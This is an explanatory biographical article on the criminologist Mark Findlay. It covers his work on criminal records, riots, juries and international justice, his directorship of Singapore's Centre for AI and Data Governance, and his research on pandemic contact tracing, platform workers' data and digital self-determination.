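# Mark Findlay: from criminology to the governance of AI and data

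## What did Findlay do in criminology and criminal justice?

Mark Findlay is an Australian-trained lawyer and criminologist. He worked for about four decades on prisons, juries, policing and international courts, and later led a research centre on artificial intelligence and data in Singapore. Criminology is the study of crime, its causes and how societies respond to it, as distinct from the rules of criminal law. Findlay trained in law first and came to criminology through work on prisons and police files.

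### Training and first posts

Findlay's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a BA (1973) and a law degree (1975) from the Australian National University, a master's in law from Sydney (1978) and a diploma in criminology from Edinburgh (1979). In 1976–77, while still an articled clerk in a Sydney solicitors' firm, Findlay represented the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties before the royal commission into the state's prisons. Findlay continued to work on prisons, publishing an early book, *The State of the Prison* (1982), that critiques prison reform, and sitting from 1981 to 1985 on the council that advised the state's minister for prisons.

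Findlay's first academic post was at Trinity College Dublin, as Reid professor of criminal law, criminology and penology from 1979 to 1981, and Findlay's writing there covered political prisoners and terrorism in Ireland. Findlay then spent six years at Mitchell College in Bathurst, a country town west of Sydney, and ran a centre for justice studies there from 1983. After teaching in Hong Kong from 1988 to 1990, Findlay joined the University of Sydney's law faculty and became its professor of criminal justice in 2000. Findlay was based in Sydney for most of the two decades before moving to Singapore in 2009, but also worked in the South Pacific (1995–98) and held part-time chairs at Nottingham (2000–06) and Leeds (from 2007).

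Findlay's CV dates his term as head of the Sydney law department to 1988–89, when he was in Hong Kong. An older profile at The Conversation gives 1998–99, which fits the rest of his career much better.

### Police files and privacy

Findlay's first research job was at the New South Wales Privacy Committee. The state had set it up in 1975 to study privacy, report to the minister and investigate complaints, according to NSW State Archives' *Privacy Committee*. Findlay's CV dates the job to 1978–79, but the initials "MF" appear in the reference line of a Committee paper from November 1977, so the job probably started earlier. The papers were issued in the Committee's name, so nobody can say with confidence which sentences Findlay wrote.

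Findlay and Graham Greenleaf wrote *The Use of Criminal Records in the Public Sector* (1977) for the New South Wales Privacy Committee. Complaints about criminal records were the second largest group the Committee received, after credit reporting. Its researchers found that in 1976 the Public Service Board had police check 28,745 names, of which 1,760 (about 6 per cent) had a record. The Public Transport Commission checked 7,082 and found records for 1,491 (about 21 per cent). Agencies also learned of convictions from questions on application forms, from court clerks, and from rules requiring licence-holders to report their own offences. These practices had developed piecemeal, with no single body in charge.

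The Committee did not find much outright abuse. In its experience agencies seldom held an old conviction against anyone. The larger harm was that people with a record never applied, because they expected a refusal. It proposed four principles to go into a Criminal Record (Fair Practices) Act:

- no questions about convictions more than ten years old;
- no checking without the person's knowledge;
- no adverse decision before the person has had a chance to discuss it;
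- a right to have any adverse decision reviewed.

The principles did not affect how police and courts used records in criminal cases, according to an abstract of the New South Wales Privacy Committee report.

A companion paper, the New South Wales Privacy Committee's *The Collection, Storage and Dissemination of Criminal Records by the Police* (1978), dealt with police practice. Findlay's full initials appear in its reference line. (The CV dates both papers to 1979. They were first published as drafts for comment, and the Committee's *Criminal Records* (1979) is a later version of the police paper.) The paper examined the Criminal Records Office, which held about two million names and served as the central index for every police force in Australia. The office added about 50,000 names a year and removed about 1,000, mostly of people who had died.

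The Committee thought the office was well run and made twenty proposals for tightening it. The worst weakness was that anyone who knew the procedure and a serving officer's number could telephone and hear a person's record read out. The office logged calls only by date, so tracing who had looked at one person's card meant searching as many as 450,000 entries a year. The Committee wanted the date of each access written on the card itself. It also wanted senior officers to make random checks on enquiries, where possible by asking the person whose record it was. An official who leaked a record faced a fine of $10 to $40, and the Committee proposed a maximum of $2,000 or a month in prison.

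Its other main concern was how long the office kept records. The office kept entries even after a court dismissed the charge. The Committee proposed deleting these automatically, unless a magistrate agreed on public safety grounds to let police hold the entry for up to ten more years. For old minor convictions, it had evidence from an experiment in the early 1970s, when police removed about 125,000 inactive cards and needed to restore only about 1 per cent. This suggested that most of the material had no further police use.

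The Committee sided with the police on fingerprinting, which is a little surprising for a privacy body. Although it disliked fingerprinting as a physical intrusion, it asked for a clear legal power to take prints by reasonable force, because prints prevent one person's convictions from being recorded on another's card and let people prove that a record is not theirs.

The most forward-looking chapter is about computers. Police were planning to put terminals in stations, and the Committee worried about what would be lost. Under the card system a clerk could question an odd request, whereas anyone with the right code could get information from a terminal. The planned log would identify the machine but not the officer using it. Designers would have to decide in advance which facts the system could hold, and users would tend to trust whatever appeared on the screen. The paper retells two American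 cases. In one, police arrested a Black man as a car thief because he shared a name and description with the suspect, who was white; the computer record did not include race. In the other, a patrolman shot dead a driver named Frank Booth after a computer mistakenly matched his 1975 registration to a stolen one from 1971. The two cases illustrate how such errors happened, though they are little evidence of how often. The Committee concluded from them that every enquiry should be logged under the officer's own number, and that offences should be coded so that old ones could be found and removed.

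The paper with the most visible effect concerned the Special Branch, the police unit that watched political groups. An initial inquiry in 1977 relied on answers from police rather than the files, and found no need for action. Then a judge in South Australia exposed that state's political dossiers, and the New South Wales premier arranged for the Committee to inspect the files. *The Salisbury Affair* (1979), a law review article, summarises what the Committee found and gives a total of almost 80,000 records on people and organisations. About 35 per cent of the files dealt with communism and about 15 per cent with groups such as environmentalists, prison reformers and the women's movement. Some people had a card because they had parked near a Communist Party meeting. The Committee advised the Branch to confine itself to political violence and stop recording dissent, and in June 1978 the government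 announced that it had destroyed 50,000 of the records.

The CV lists Findlay as the sole author of this report, but that overstates his part. In February 1978, people close to the Committee said the Committee was heavily rewriting the draft, according to The Press' *Report rejected* (1978).

The reform did not last either. The Police Integrity Commission's *Report to Parliament Regarding the Former Special Branch* (1998) found that police had reworded the Branch's objectives and, some years later, written a practice manual, but had ignored the recommendation for outside supervision. The Branch went on collecting information about people who posed no threat until the police commissioner disbanded it in March 1997, when its master index held 58,150 cards.

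### Riots at the Bathurst races

While working in Bathurst, Findlay joined Chris Cunneen, Rob Lynch and Vernon Tupper to study the causes of clashes between police and spectators at the town's Easter motorcycle races. The races drew large crowds each year, and the clashes took place from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. *Youth, Class and Subcultures in Riots at the Bathurst Bike Races* (Cunneen and Lynch, 1993) describes how regular conflict between police and young spectators grew into riots.

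The research plan dates from a 1984 grant application. It combined an analysis of press coverage, a review of other research, fieldwork on what bikers did at their gatherings, and direct observation of the 1985 and 1986 races. The second of the project's two reports, which the Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) has put online, lists these sources and a questionnaire for riders. *Dynamics of Collective Conflict* (Cunneen, Findlay and colleagues, 1988), which came out of the first report, covers the history and culture of the riots and the official response to them. Findlay estimates his share of the book at a quarter.

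In the conference paper *Crisis of Policing Public Disorder*, Findlay (1986) argues that police are part of a riot's development at every stage and can become its target. The history of the races supports this up to a point. Crowds in the 1950s caused trouble but did not direct it at the police. By the 1960s, young people and officers were clashing violently over control. If Findlay is right, sending more police after each bad year may help cause the next one.

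The later fieldwork tested a similar idea. Researchers observed five motorcycle events in New South Wales and Victoria and compared how the police and the crowd behaved. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing the Bathurst motor cycle races* reports that highly visible policing was associated with more hostility to police, less enjoyment, lower attendance and lower takings for the organisers. Rowdiness was also closely associated with unrestricted alcohol. Five events is a small sample, and police turn out in force where they expect trouble, so some of the hostility may have come before the heavy policing. The historical evidence helps because it follows one event over thirty years, though drinking, youth culture and the size of the crowd may also have changed in that time.

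### Who sat on Hong Kong's juries

Findlay had been writing about the jury with the legal scholar Peter Duff since 1982, mainly about how jurors were vetted and about political attacks on juries. In Hong Kong they could study a jury system taken from England. The colony's higher courts worked in English, even though most residents spoke Cantonese.

Duff and Findlay carried out the Hong Kong Jury Project with Carla Howarth and a fourth colleague, Chan. They studied whom juries represented, how much jurors understood, and what the institution meant politically with the handover to China due in 1997. In *The Hong Kong Jury* (1990), Duff, Findlay and Howarth call the jury "not in the least representative" of the community and add that nobody had tried to make it so. Much of the reason was that jurors needed English, which excluded a large part of the population before selection began. A defendant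 might well face jurors from a different class who followed the evidence in a second language.

To answer the second question, the team surveyed jurors. *Common Law in an Uncommon Courtroom*, a later book on court interpreting, reviews the results. Its headings show that the survey covered the jurors' backgrounds, their understanding of the proceedings, how that understanding related to verdicts, and their suggestions for improvement. The team published the full account in *Juries* (1992), whose publisher stressed how rare such work was, since courts in most countries keep researchers away from jurors.

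A survey of this kind is limited because it records how much jurors think they understood, and a juror who has misunderstood a legal direction may not know it. Eva Ng, a scholar at the University of Hong Kong, later studied jurors' comprehension differently, using recordings of two High Court jury trials and an appeal judgment that quashed a jury's verdict. Ng notes that the early 1990s survey had until then been the only one to shed light on the issue. Findlay kept working on the subject after leaving Hong Kong, with a report on jury management in New South Wales, advice on the revival of jury trials in Russia, and a 2001 article on how to help jurors with complex evidence.

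### The Sydney Institute of Criminology

The Sydney Institute of Criminology, a research centre at the University of Sydney, says its members today work on subjects ranging from consent laws to corporate crime. Findlay was connected with it from 1990 to 2016, but accounts of the role conflict. One list in Findlay's CV includes only deputy directorships, in 1991–1999 and 1996–2005. Another lists Findlay as director in 1990–1995 and 2005–2006. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Mark Findlay* describes Findlay as having been director "for many years".

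The Sydney Institute of Criminology's year-by-year list, *Appendix 1*, names Findlay as director from 1990 to 1994 and again in 2006, and as deputy director from 1997 to 2005 and from 2007 to 2016. It has no entry for Findlay in 1995 or 1996, the first years of the South Pacific post. That makes six years as director and nineteen as deputy, the last seven of them after the move to Singapore. "For many years" is a fair description of Findlay's association with the institute, but it somewhat overstates the time as director.

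During the first term Findlay also did a good deal of commissioned work for the state police, including a review of safety in police custody and a history of the Tactical Response Group, a squad for public order and armed incidents.

### Crime and globalisation

In 1995 Findlay became the first professor of law at the University of the South Pacific, which serves a dozen or so island countries, and set up its law school. He wrote *The Globalisation of Crime* (1999) in those years, and the setting matters to its argument. Fiji and Vanuatu had English-style criminal codes, village authorities with their own penalties, and economies opening quickly to foreign money. Findlay calls such societies "transitional cultures".

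In the book, Findlay argues against studying crime one country at a time, as a domestic social problem. He treats crime as a set of relationships among offenders, victims, customers and the people who police them, and argues that these relationships can be understood only in context. Globalisation changes that context by spreading consumer markets and the desire to take part in them, while leaving some communities with few lawful ways to do so, so crime becomes one of their options. Crime also contributes to globalisation, because trades such as drug trafficking and money laundering help to tie economies together by opening routes, moving capital and corrupting officials.

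Findlay argues for analysing criminal enterprise like any other business, in terms of profit, opportunity, competition and regulation. The analysis should also include policing, because a crackdown that removes some sellers without reducing demand can raise the profits of those who remain.

This theory works well as a way of looking at organised crime and corruption, but it is harder to test as an explanation. If globalisation produces crime and crime produces globalisation, almost any trend can fit, and the theory gives no estimate of the size of either effect. It also explains profitable crime better than, for example, domestic violence. Findlay later gathered some quantitative evidence in Papua New Guinea, through community crime surveys in Port Moresby and Bougainville in 2004 and a survey of businesses as victims of crime in 2006.

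### Retribution and repair in international trials

Findlay's last large project of this period was on international criminal justice, which covers the courts, tribunals and principles used to try genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United Nations had created tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and the permanent International Criminal Court opened in 2002. From 1999, Findlay worked with Ralph Henham of Nottingham Law School on a comparative study of criminal trials, which led to *Transforming International Criminal Justice* (2005) and *Beyond Punishment* (2010).

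They thought the division of labour between retributive and restorative justice was failing. The tribunals mainly practised retributive justice, which punishes offenders in proportion to their guilt. They could convict a few leaders and still leave the survivors with little sense that the court had acted for them. Restorative justice aims to repair the harm to victims and communities, and after a war truth commissions or local ceremonies usually took on that task, outside the courtroom. The commissions could hear thousands of survivors but could not convict anyone.

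Findlay and Henham proposed that judges pursue both aims within the trial itself. Judges would have wider discretion and a duty to consider the communities that had suffered. They could let victims give their accounts, encourage acknowledgement or mediation where the parties would accept it, and seek an outcome that served repair as well as punishment. The proposal went beyond the International Criminal Court's founding statute, which lets victims present their views and seek reparations but keeps the trial centred on the guilt of the accused.

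This approach is hardest to reconcile with the rights of the accused. Defendants who deny the charge can hardly take part in repairing the harm, and pressure to admit responsibility is in tension with the presumption of innocence. A judge who has spent weeks helping victims and a defendant towards a settlement may also struggle to rule impartially if the talks fail. Findlay and Henham argued that a court is a safer place for this work than a forum without rules of procedure or a duty to protect rights. That is a good argument against leaving repair to informal bodies, but a weaker answer for defendants who say the prosecution has the wrong person. For them, the older practice of reaching a verdict before attempting repair still looks safer.

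A second difficulty is deciding who counts as the victim community. In Rwanda or Bosnia, several groups had suffered and each blamed another, so a court that set out to serve "the victims" would first have to choose among them, often based on facts in dispute at the trial.

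## How did a criminologist come to lead an AI research centre?

Findlay joined the law school of Singapore Management University (SMU) as a professor in 2009. According to his CV, he also held the Sydney chair until 2016 and the part-time Leeds chair until 2012. He continued his work in criminology, publishing a textbook on international and comparative criminal justice in 2013, several articles on organised crime in Asia, and a 2018 book with Chuah on what international criminal law could learn from tort, the law of civil wrongs.

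Alongside this work, Findlay also studied regulation, which covers every way of steering conduct, of which criminal punishment is only one. Findlay's 2020 CV lists 28 books and 130 articles and chapters, none with artificial intelligence in the title. Findlay came to AI through work on markets, property and labour rather than computing.

### From crime to regulation

Findlay's *Contemporary Challenges in Regulating Global Crises* (2013) is about how people who share a danger come to cooperate. In a process he calls "regulatory sociability", communities move from self-interest to mutual interest as they see that a shared risk means a shared fate. The book's cases range from new media and the ownership of the human body to finance and the environment. Findlay thinks the transition may even be inevitable, which seems too strong. Countries that share a risk often disagree about who should pay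 to reduce it, and the rich ones may hope their money will protect them.

In an endorsement on the publisher's page for Findlay's *Contemporary Challenges in Regulating Global Crises* (2013), Eric Wilson of Monash University places this kind of regulatory scholarship within critical criminology, the branch concerned with who has the power to define crime and whose interests the definition serves. Endorsements are promotional, but Wilson's view is plausible. Findlay had already analysed crime as a business in *The Globalisation of Crime*, and lawful business is a closely related subject.

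Findlay's next book, *Regulatory Worlds* (2014), dealt with the gap between rich and poor countries. He wrote it with Lim Si Wei, then a postgraduate student at Leiden, and estimates that about 70 per cent of it is his. Findlay and Lim take what they call a "South World" view of markets and ask how regulation could serve social sustainability instead of growth. In a companion article, *Relevance of the regulatory state in North/South intersections* (2014), they object to judging societies in the South against the "regulatory state", a model of government drawn from richer countries. They ask instead how far a market remains part of the society around it. That question comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, and it recurs in most of what Findlay wrote about markets in the following years.

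### Embedding, and the case of the migrant worker

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi argued that markets are normally embedded in social relations such as family, custom and political duty, and do damage when they are cut loose, or dis-embedded. The danger is greatest with land, labour and money, which he called fictitious commodities because people trade them although nobody produced them for sale. An unemployed worker still has to eat, whereas unsold steel can be stored until the price recovers. Polanyi also thought that societies defend themselves. As Goodwin (2018) explains in *Rethinking the Double Movement*, he described a "double movement" in industrial economies, in which markets expanded and countermovements arose to limit them.

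Findlay applied the idea most fully to migrant labour. *Migrant Labour and the Failure of Legal Regulation* (Findlay and Lim, 2015) covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. It follows workers through the stages of migration and examines the law of contract and agency at each one.

For example, suppose a woman leaves a village in Java for domestic work in Singapore. An agent finds her the job for a fee, and she signs a contract with a family she has never met. On paper, two free parties have agreed a price, but she signs while in debt to the agent, and the relatives and neighbours who might have taken her side in a dispute are in another country. The sale of her labour has separated it from the relationships that used to protect her. A court that asks only whether she signed will enforce the contract and help maintain that separation.

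Findlay and Lim think this hands-off approach cannot last. They expect it to widen gaps in wealth and erode the social and political bonds that labour markets depend on. They also doubt that declarations of workers' rights will help, because migrants cannot enforce those rights. They want the law to protect dignity instead, by opening up access to private property.

In *Property, Labour and Legal Regulation*, Findlay (2015) uses "property" to mean more than land or savings. He describes work as a social bond in which workers should take part, and seems to want the law to recognise that a worker has a stake in the job. From a comparison of the European Union with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, he concludes that adding more regulation will not be enough, because what matters is whether it serves human values or market interests. The chapter titles, such as "Agents, pirates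 or slavers", give a fair idea of the book's tone.

The diagnosis is better than the remedy. Contract law tends to assume that the parties can look after themselves, and many migrants cannot. But a worker who cannot enforce a right to her wages will hardly find it easier to enforce a stake in her job, since she faces the same employer, the same courts and the same fear of being sent home. Embedded life also has drawbacks, since family and village ties can hold people in unpaid work, and some migrants leave partly to escape them.

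Polanyi's interpreters disagree about whether an economy can be dis-embedded at all. Goodwin's *Double Movements and Disembedded Economies* (2022) describes the sociologist Fred Block's view that nineteenth-century liberals never managed it, because the state had to keep regulating land, labour and money. If Block is right, no market is ever fully separate from law and politics, and "dis-embedded" describes a market whose rules favour the stronger side. Findlay's conclusion about whom regulation should serve largely survives this objection. His prediction that dis-embedded markets will destroy themselves is less secure, because a market with unfair rules can last a long time.

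Findlay later argued that law itself helps to separate markets from society. In *Masking neo-liberal development* (2017), the example is foreign investment in poorer countries. Advocates of free trade promise that the rule of law will bring certainty and predictable business. Findlay argues that this language of liberty and equality hides how unequal the trading partners are, and so helps to widen the separation. This adds to Polanyi's account and makes lawyers partly responsible for the problem.

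### What could carry over to data

The last of the four regulation books, *Law's Regulatory Relevance?* (2017), comes closest to Findlay's later subject, the governance of AI and data. In it, he criticises an economic model that values property through scarcity, and wants the law to treat property as a set of social relations again. One chapter is about "re-embedding" property through law. According to the library summary, the book's main cases include the information economy and the pressure it puts on the law of theft and intellectual property.

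Several parts of the argument fit personal data, though the parallels drawn here are inferences from the books and not steps that Findlay took in them:

- Personal data resembles labour in Polanyi's scheme. It comes out of people's lives, mostly without being made for sale, and companies then trade it far from the people it describes.
- The migrant's contract resembles the terms that users accept when they install an app. They have formally agreed, but had no power to change anything.
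- A file costs almost nothing to copy, so its holder can make it scarce only by keeping others out. That is the kind of property Findlay was criticising in 2017.

The comparison between data and labour has limits. A worker who loses a job loses an income, but a person whose data a company copies still has whatever they had before, and any harm may be small or hard to trace. Arguments that data use is exploitative therefore need more evidence than the same arguments about migrant domestic work.

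Findlay's later work gives firmer evidence of continuity. In March 2019, when he was already deputy director of the AI centre, he gave a conference paper on Polanyi, markets and law. His 2020 CV lists a handbook, then under contract, on regulating AI and big data in emerging economies, which combines the new subject with his "South World" interests of 2014.

### The founding of the centre

The Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG) began with a government competition. In January 2018 Singapore's National Research Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency responsible for the digital and media industries, invited the country's universities and other higher education institutes to bid for a research programme on the governance of AI and data use. Singapore Management University (2018) announced on 5 June that its law school had won. The grant was S$4.5 million over five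 years, which Asian Scientist's *SMU Launches US$3.3 Million Center For AI And Data Governance* (2018) converts to about US$3.3 million. It was the law school's largest grant since it opened in 2007.

The funders wanted research that would inform Singapore's policy and make the country a leading international voice on the subject. In the same month, the government announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, meant to encourage companies to adopt AI accountably. When the centre opened on 24 September 2018, Singapore Management University (2018) listed supporting the council's work as one of the centre's purposes. The council's chair, V. K. Rajah, welcomed the centre as a source of ideas for policymakers.

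Goh Yihan, the dean of the law school, became the first director, and Findlay was a deputy director from the start. The centre had eight projects in three streams, covering society, industry and commerce, on topics ranging from driverless vehicles and financial technology to intellectual property. Findlay led the project on how AI and data-driven technologies would change Singapore's labour force. This project is the most direct link between his books on regulation and the new post, because he had spent several years writing about how markets affect workers.

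It was still a slightly odd match, because Findlay had spent those years criticising regulation that serves markets, while the university presented the centre as a contribution to the digital economy. The centre's expert panel included people from Microsoft, the bank DBS and the law firm Linklaters, as well as academics and officials. Microsoft later paid for a series of meetings on AI governance in Asia, which the centre hosted.

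*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) describes Singapore's approach to AI as largely voluntary, with guidance and standards for companies and no general AI law. The media development authority, one of the centre's public funders, launched the best-known guidance, the Model Framework for AI Governance, in 2019. The centre was therefore studying policies made by one of its funders. Many policy research centres are in this position, and it does not show that anyone interfered with the work, but it is relevant to reading the centre's assessments of Singapore.

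### When Findlay became director

Official accounts of when Findlay became director differ by three months. Lee Pey Woan, Goh's successor as dean, announced the end of Findlay's term in *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship* and wrote that he had taken over on 1 January 2020 and served for three years. In a June 2020 newsletter from the SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance (2020), Goh wrote, "on 1 April 2020, I handed over the directorship".

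Goh's date is more likely to be right. He handed over the job himself and wrote about it within about three months, while Lee wrote almost three years later and may have rounded to calendar years. Findlay's message in the newsletter also points to April, since he describes taking over as the pandemic was disrupting everyone's working life. He may have been doing some of the job from January. The 2020 CV does not settle the date, because it lists only the deputy directorship.

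These documents don't explain why Goh chose Findlay either. Goh mentions Findlay's more than ten years in the law school, his time as a deputy director, the labour project and a newer project on AI ethics. Findlay seems to have been promoted as an experienced colleague who already knew the centre, and there is no sign that the university was looking for an AI specialist. The centre was already active when he took over. In its first year, its members had produced 16 working papers and 12 research articles and held 28 seminars.

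Lee credits Findlay with driving the centre's research direction. She also names three particular activities:

- setting up the AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia, a forum for discussing ethics with the people who build AI systems;
- membership of the Global AI Ethics Consortium run by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence;
- co-teaching an online course on AI, law and ethics with the British Institute of International and Comparative Law.

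Farewell notices tend to be generous, and the first item in this one needs some adjustment. The 2020 newsletter says that Findlay launched the hub with Josephine Seah, a research associate. It also lists the hub among the work of the centre's first year, so the hub probably started before Findlay became director.

The date Findlay's term ended is clearer. According to Lee, Jason Grant Allen, a lawyer who works on technology and property, took over on 1 January 2023. Singapore Management University's staff page *Jason Grant Allen* also gives January 2023, although Allen's own CV (Allen, 2025) gives 2022. Counting from Goh's date, Findlay was director for two years and nine months. He stayed at the centre as a professorial research fellow, an appointment due to run until 31 December 2023, according to Lee's notice.

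### What became of the centre

SMU no longer has a Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG). Its successor, the SMU Centre for Digital Law, describes itself as the product of a merger between CAIDG and the Centre for Computational Law, whose work included writing legal rules in a form that computers can process. The SMU School of Law's annual report for 2019, *Embracing Change in an Evolving World*, records a grant of S$15 million from the National Research Foundation to the Centre for Computational Law, more than three times what CAIDG had received.

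The merger took place after Findlay's directorship, most likely in 2024. In August 2023 the *About* page of the SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG) still called the computational law centre its "sister centre". (The page gives 2019 as CAIDG's founding year, but its phrase "five years on" fits the 2018 launch better.) A February 2024 report on AI and intellectual property carries CAIDG's name, and Allen became director of the new centre that year.

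Findlay directed CAIDG but never the SMU Centre for Digital Law, the merged centre that succeeded it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the new centre includes its predecessors' work in its own record. It lists a September 2023 symposium on online harms among its events, and its publications page goes back to 2019 and includes papers by Findlay. However, its remit is wider than CAIDG's, and its *Research Clusters* cover the digital economy, society and government. It also has a laboratory for computational law.

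## What did Findlay's research on AI and data argue?

As director, Findlay wrote mainly about data governance, the rules and practices that decide who may collect, use, share and profit from data. Most of this work came out between 2020 and 2022 as working papers, usually written with colleagues at the centre. The papers covered contact tracing, delivery apps and criminal courts, and found a similar imbalance in each. Data subjects, the people the data is about, often did not know what others held or did with it. As a remedy, Findlay came to favour digital self-determination, the idea that people and their communities should have a real say over data about them, through negotiated access rather than ownership.

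### Contact tracing and trust

In May 2020, as governments were building systems to track the spread of COVID-19, Findlay, Loke and colleagues (2020) asked in *Ethics, AI, Mass Data and Pandemic Challenges* what would happen to these systems and the personal data in them after the emergency. In *Regulating Personal Data Usage in COVID-19 Control Conditions*, Findlay and Remolina (2020) then surveyed the options for regulating that data.

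In *AI and Data Use*, a review of public unease published in September, Wee and Findlay (2020) argue that a surveillance technology works less well when people distrust it or the authorities behind it. A voluntary tracing app needs many users. If distrust keeps people away, the app misses contacts and the virus keeps spreading, which gives the public another reason to doubt the app.

Wee and Findlay compare two systems in Singapore. TraceTogether was a voluntary app that ran constantly in the background and recorded which other phones came near. SafeEntry was a compulsory check-in, for which people scanned a code at the door of a mall or office. Wee and Findlay report that SafeEntry caused less resentment, even though it was compulsory. They think scanning a code felt more like a choice, because people decided when to go out and could see what the scan was for. They concede that this choice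 may have been illusory, since people cannot avoid essential services and both systems sent data to a central government store. TraceTogether users also had to share their logs if they tested positive, and refusing was an offence.

Trust was also easy to lose in Poland and Germany. Polish developers planned to use an app to control how many shoppers entered malls, but officials dropped the idea after complaints about freedom of movement. More than 15 million people had signed up to Germany's app before reports that a technical fault had stopped it working on many phones for up to five weeks.

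Wee and Findlay wanted governments to involve citizens in designing and running such systems, and in shutting them down. They praised Australia for writing privacy protections for its app into law. Their other model was Taiwan, where a volunteer programmer mapped pharmacies' stocks of masks and the digital minister, Audrey Tang, then invited others to build on the official data. They also wanted a timetable for destroying pandemic data. They thought an expiry date in the law was not enough, partly because promising an end can persuade people to accept measures they would otherwise reject.

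The evidence for all this is fairly thin. Wee and Findlay used news reports, social media posts, app reviews and other people's research, and acknowledge that they did no survey of their own. They could show that people complained, but not how much distrust reduced the use of any app. Taiwan's mask map is a good example of cooperation, but not evidence about contact tracing.

Singapore's later experience suggests that incentives also mattered. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore to mitigate COVID-19* reports that more people adopted digital tracing because the government linked it to vaccination rules for entering public venues. Someone who wants to eat out may install an app without trusting it. The study's datasets have since been deleted, as Singapore's pandemic law required, so on this point the country did roughly what Wee and Findlay had asked.

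Findlay also came to doubt that ethical guidelines alone could earn public confidence. In a 2020 paper summarised in the Centre for AI and Data Governance's *COVID-19 Responses* (2021), he proposed adding compliance with a "thick" version of the rule of law, under which citizens help make emergency policy and can seek a legal remedy if it violates their rights. This is a more useful test than a list of principles because one can check whether a person harmed by a tracing system can go to court. The centre's *Our Research* lists two later papers on related questions, one with Wee on the uptake of tracing apps in Britain and Germany (2021) and one with Jane Loo on arbitrary power and compliance (2022).

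Two other pandemic papers continued Findlay's earlier work on markets. In one, he and Benjamin Tham argued that states could not rely on vaccine makers' good intentions when profits were large and competition was limited. According to the Centre for AI and Data Governance, Findlay used Polanyi's account of dis-embedded markets in the other paper to explain why financial markets were rising while economies crashed.

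### Who profits from a driver's data

Delivery workers became more important during lockdowns, but few gained from it. In *Data Imperialism*, Findlay and Seah (2020) cite a Fairwork Foundation report that found only 5 of 120 platforms had direct policies to increase workers' pay during the pandemic. About half offered payments to workers who fell ill, though workers said the money was hard to get.

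Findlay and Seah think the workers are in a weak position partly because they lack information. A platform needs records of each trip to run its service, but it can also reuse them or sell them to other companies. Some of these other uses are helpful, such as predicting traffic, but predicting an individual's behaviour to target them is more worrying. The platform and the companies that buy the data make the money, while drivers cannot see the data they produce and may not know it exists.

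Drivers also lack basic figures about the value of their work, which puts them at a disadvantage when they ask for better pay. The platform can judge them on customer ratings that it manages itself.

Findlay and Seah propose an "information loop", in which the platform gives aggregated data back to its users and AI tools help to process it. Better-informed workers could then help write the platform's rules. They call this participatory self-regulation, and distinguish it from ordinary self-regulation, which they expect to reproduce the existing balance of power. They do not want to rely on collective bargaining, because they think it rests on assumptions about employment that no longer hold.

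Findlay developed the argument in two 2021 papers with Mabel Choo. *Platform Workers, Data Dominion and Challenges to Work-life Quality* begins with how gig workers see regulation and its effect on their lives. The second, *Data Reuse and its Impacts on Digital Labour Platforms*, examines what Choo and Findlay call clandestine reuse. They describe several projects that open data for public benefit, and see organising as a way for gig workers to press their own priorities. They think neither will be enough without campaigns to tell people how companies reuse their data and what they can do about it.

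Organised workers have a more positive role here than in the 2020 paper, which is an improvement. Information helps only people who can act on it, and a driver who learns that the platform sells her data may still need the job. A group of drivers who can threaten to strike is better able to use the same information.

### Digital self-determination

In *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, Remolina and Findlay (2021) set out a theoretical framework for the idea. People were already using the term for very different policies, from treating data as property that individuals can sell to sharing it to benefit a community. Remolina and Findlay start from existing theories of self-determination and ask what they mean for a person whose life is partly recorded as data.

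Stefaan Verhulst, a data-policy researcher at New York University's GovLab, draws on Remolina and Findlay's work in *Operationalizing digital self-determination* (2023). He traces the idea to Kant's duty to respect the autonomy of others and to international law, where self-determination belongs to whole peoples. This legal history helps to explain why the framework covers communities as well as individuals. He cites Remolina and Findlay for the view that people and their data shape each other, and that control over how data represents someone is therefore a matter of personal liberty.

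Findlay's *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination* (February 2022) gives a more practical account. It describes data as essentially messages between people, and therefore always relational. The record of a food delivery, for example, concerns the driver, the customer and the restaurant, as well as the platform that stores it. A decision by any one of them about the record may affect the others.

This is one reason Findlay prefers access to ownership. Making data property starts a dispute over who owns a record that several people helped to create. Ownership also keeps others out, whereas Findlay thinks open access is more likely to encourage innovation. Verhulst adds that one person's use of data does not use it up, so private ownership could waste much of its public value. He also describes data as non-excludable, which is hard to accept for a platform's records, since the drivers complain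 that the platform excludes them. A driver with little bargaining power might also have to sign away ownership to get work, much like the migrant workers in Findlay's earlier research.

Suppose a delivery driver's customer rating falls and she starts to receive fewer orders. The platform records when she reached each restaurant, how long she waited and when she delivered the food, but it shows her only the rating. Under digital self-determination, it would first tell her what data it holds and who uses it. She could then point out that slow kitchens caused most of her late deliveries, and ask the platform not to count those against her. She and other drivers could combine their records to work out what they earn per hour, counting waiting time. She might let the platform share her routes with a traffic agency but not with an insurer. The platform would also benefit, because she could correct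 errors in its data.

This goes further than data portability, which would let her take a copy of her records to a rival company. She would also have a say in how the first platform managed the records it kept.

The platform can refuse the arrangement, which Findlay calls consensual self-regulation, and a driver who can lose her income has little to bargain with. In the 2022 answers he expects some resistance but thinks companies overestimate what they would lose. He compares the change to compulsory licensing, which requires patent holders to let others use an invention. He says such licensing enlivened markets enough to make up for the lost revenue, but gives no figures. He also warns companies that outside regulation will spread if they do not cooperate, but this will persuade only those that take the threat seriously.

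Verhulst is more explicit about what putting the idea into practice requires. He notes that enforcement is a known weakness of self-regulation and says that the parties will need some way to enforce whatever they negotiate. His plan has four parts:

- **Processes**, such as assemblies where citizens and data users agree on conditions for reuse. The GovLab set one up in New York in 2020.
- **People and organisations**, including stewards responsible for data inside a company and intermediaries who can help when bargaining power is unequal.
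- **Policies**, such as codes of conduct with a monitoring body that can penalise members for breaking them.
- **Technology**, especially shared data spaces that give participants some control over access.

An intermediary would probably help the driver most, since it could negotiate for thousands of people at once. Verhulst recognises that intermediaries bring costs and can become too powerful, and wants regulation to keep them neutral.

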